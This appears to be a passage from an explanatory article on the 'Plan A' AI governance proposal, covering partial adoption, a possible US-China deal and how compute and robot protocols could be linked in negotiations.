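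Plan A's supporters also see value in doing only part of it. Thezvi quotes Ryan Greenblatt, another of its co-authors, as saying that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to get pretty far. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he partly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, because strong American rules might come sooner and make such a deal easier to reach. A country could also adopt some integration rules, such as keeping human judges, without a deal with China.

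Negotiators could keep some of the benefits of linking the protocols without making each one depend on the others. They could trade concessions on compute for concessions on robots at the start, then write separate rules for leaving each protocol. A country that seriously violated the compute protocol might lose its permits to import robots, while a dispute over robots would go to arbitration and chip inspections would continue.
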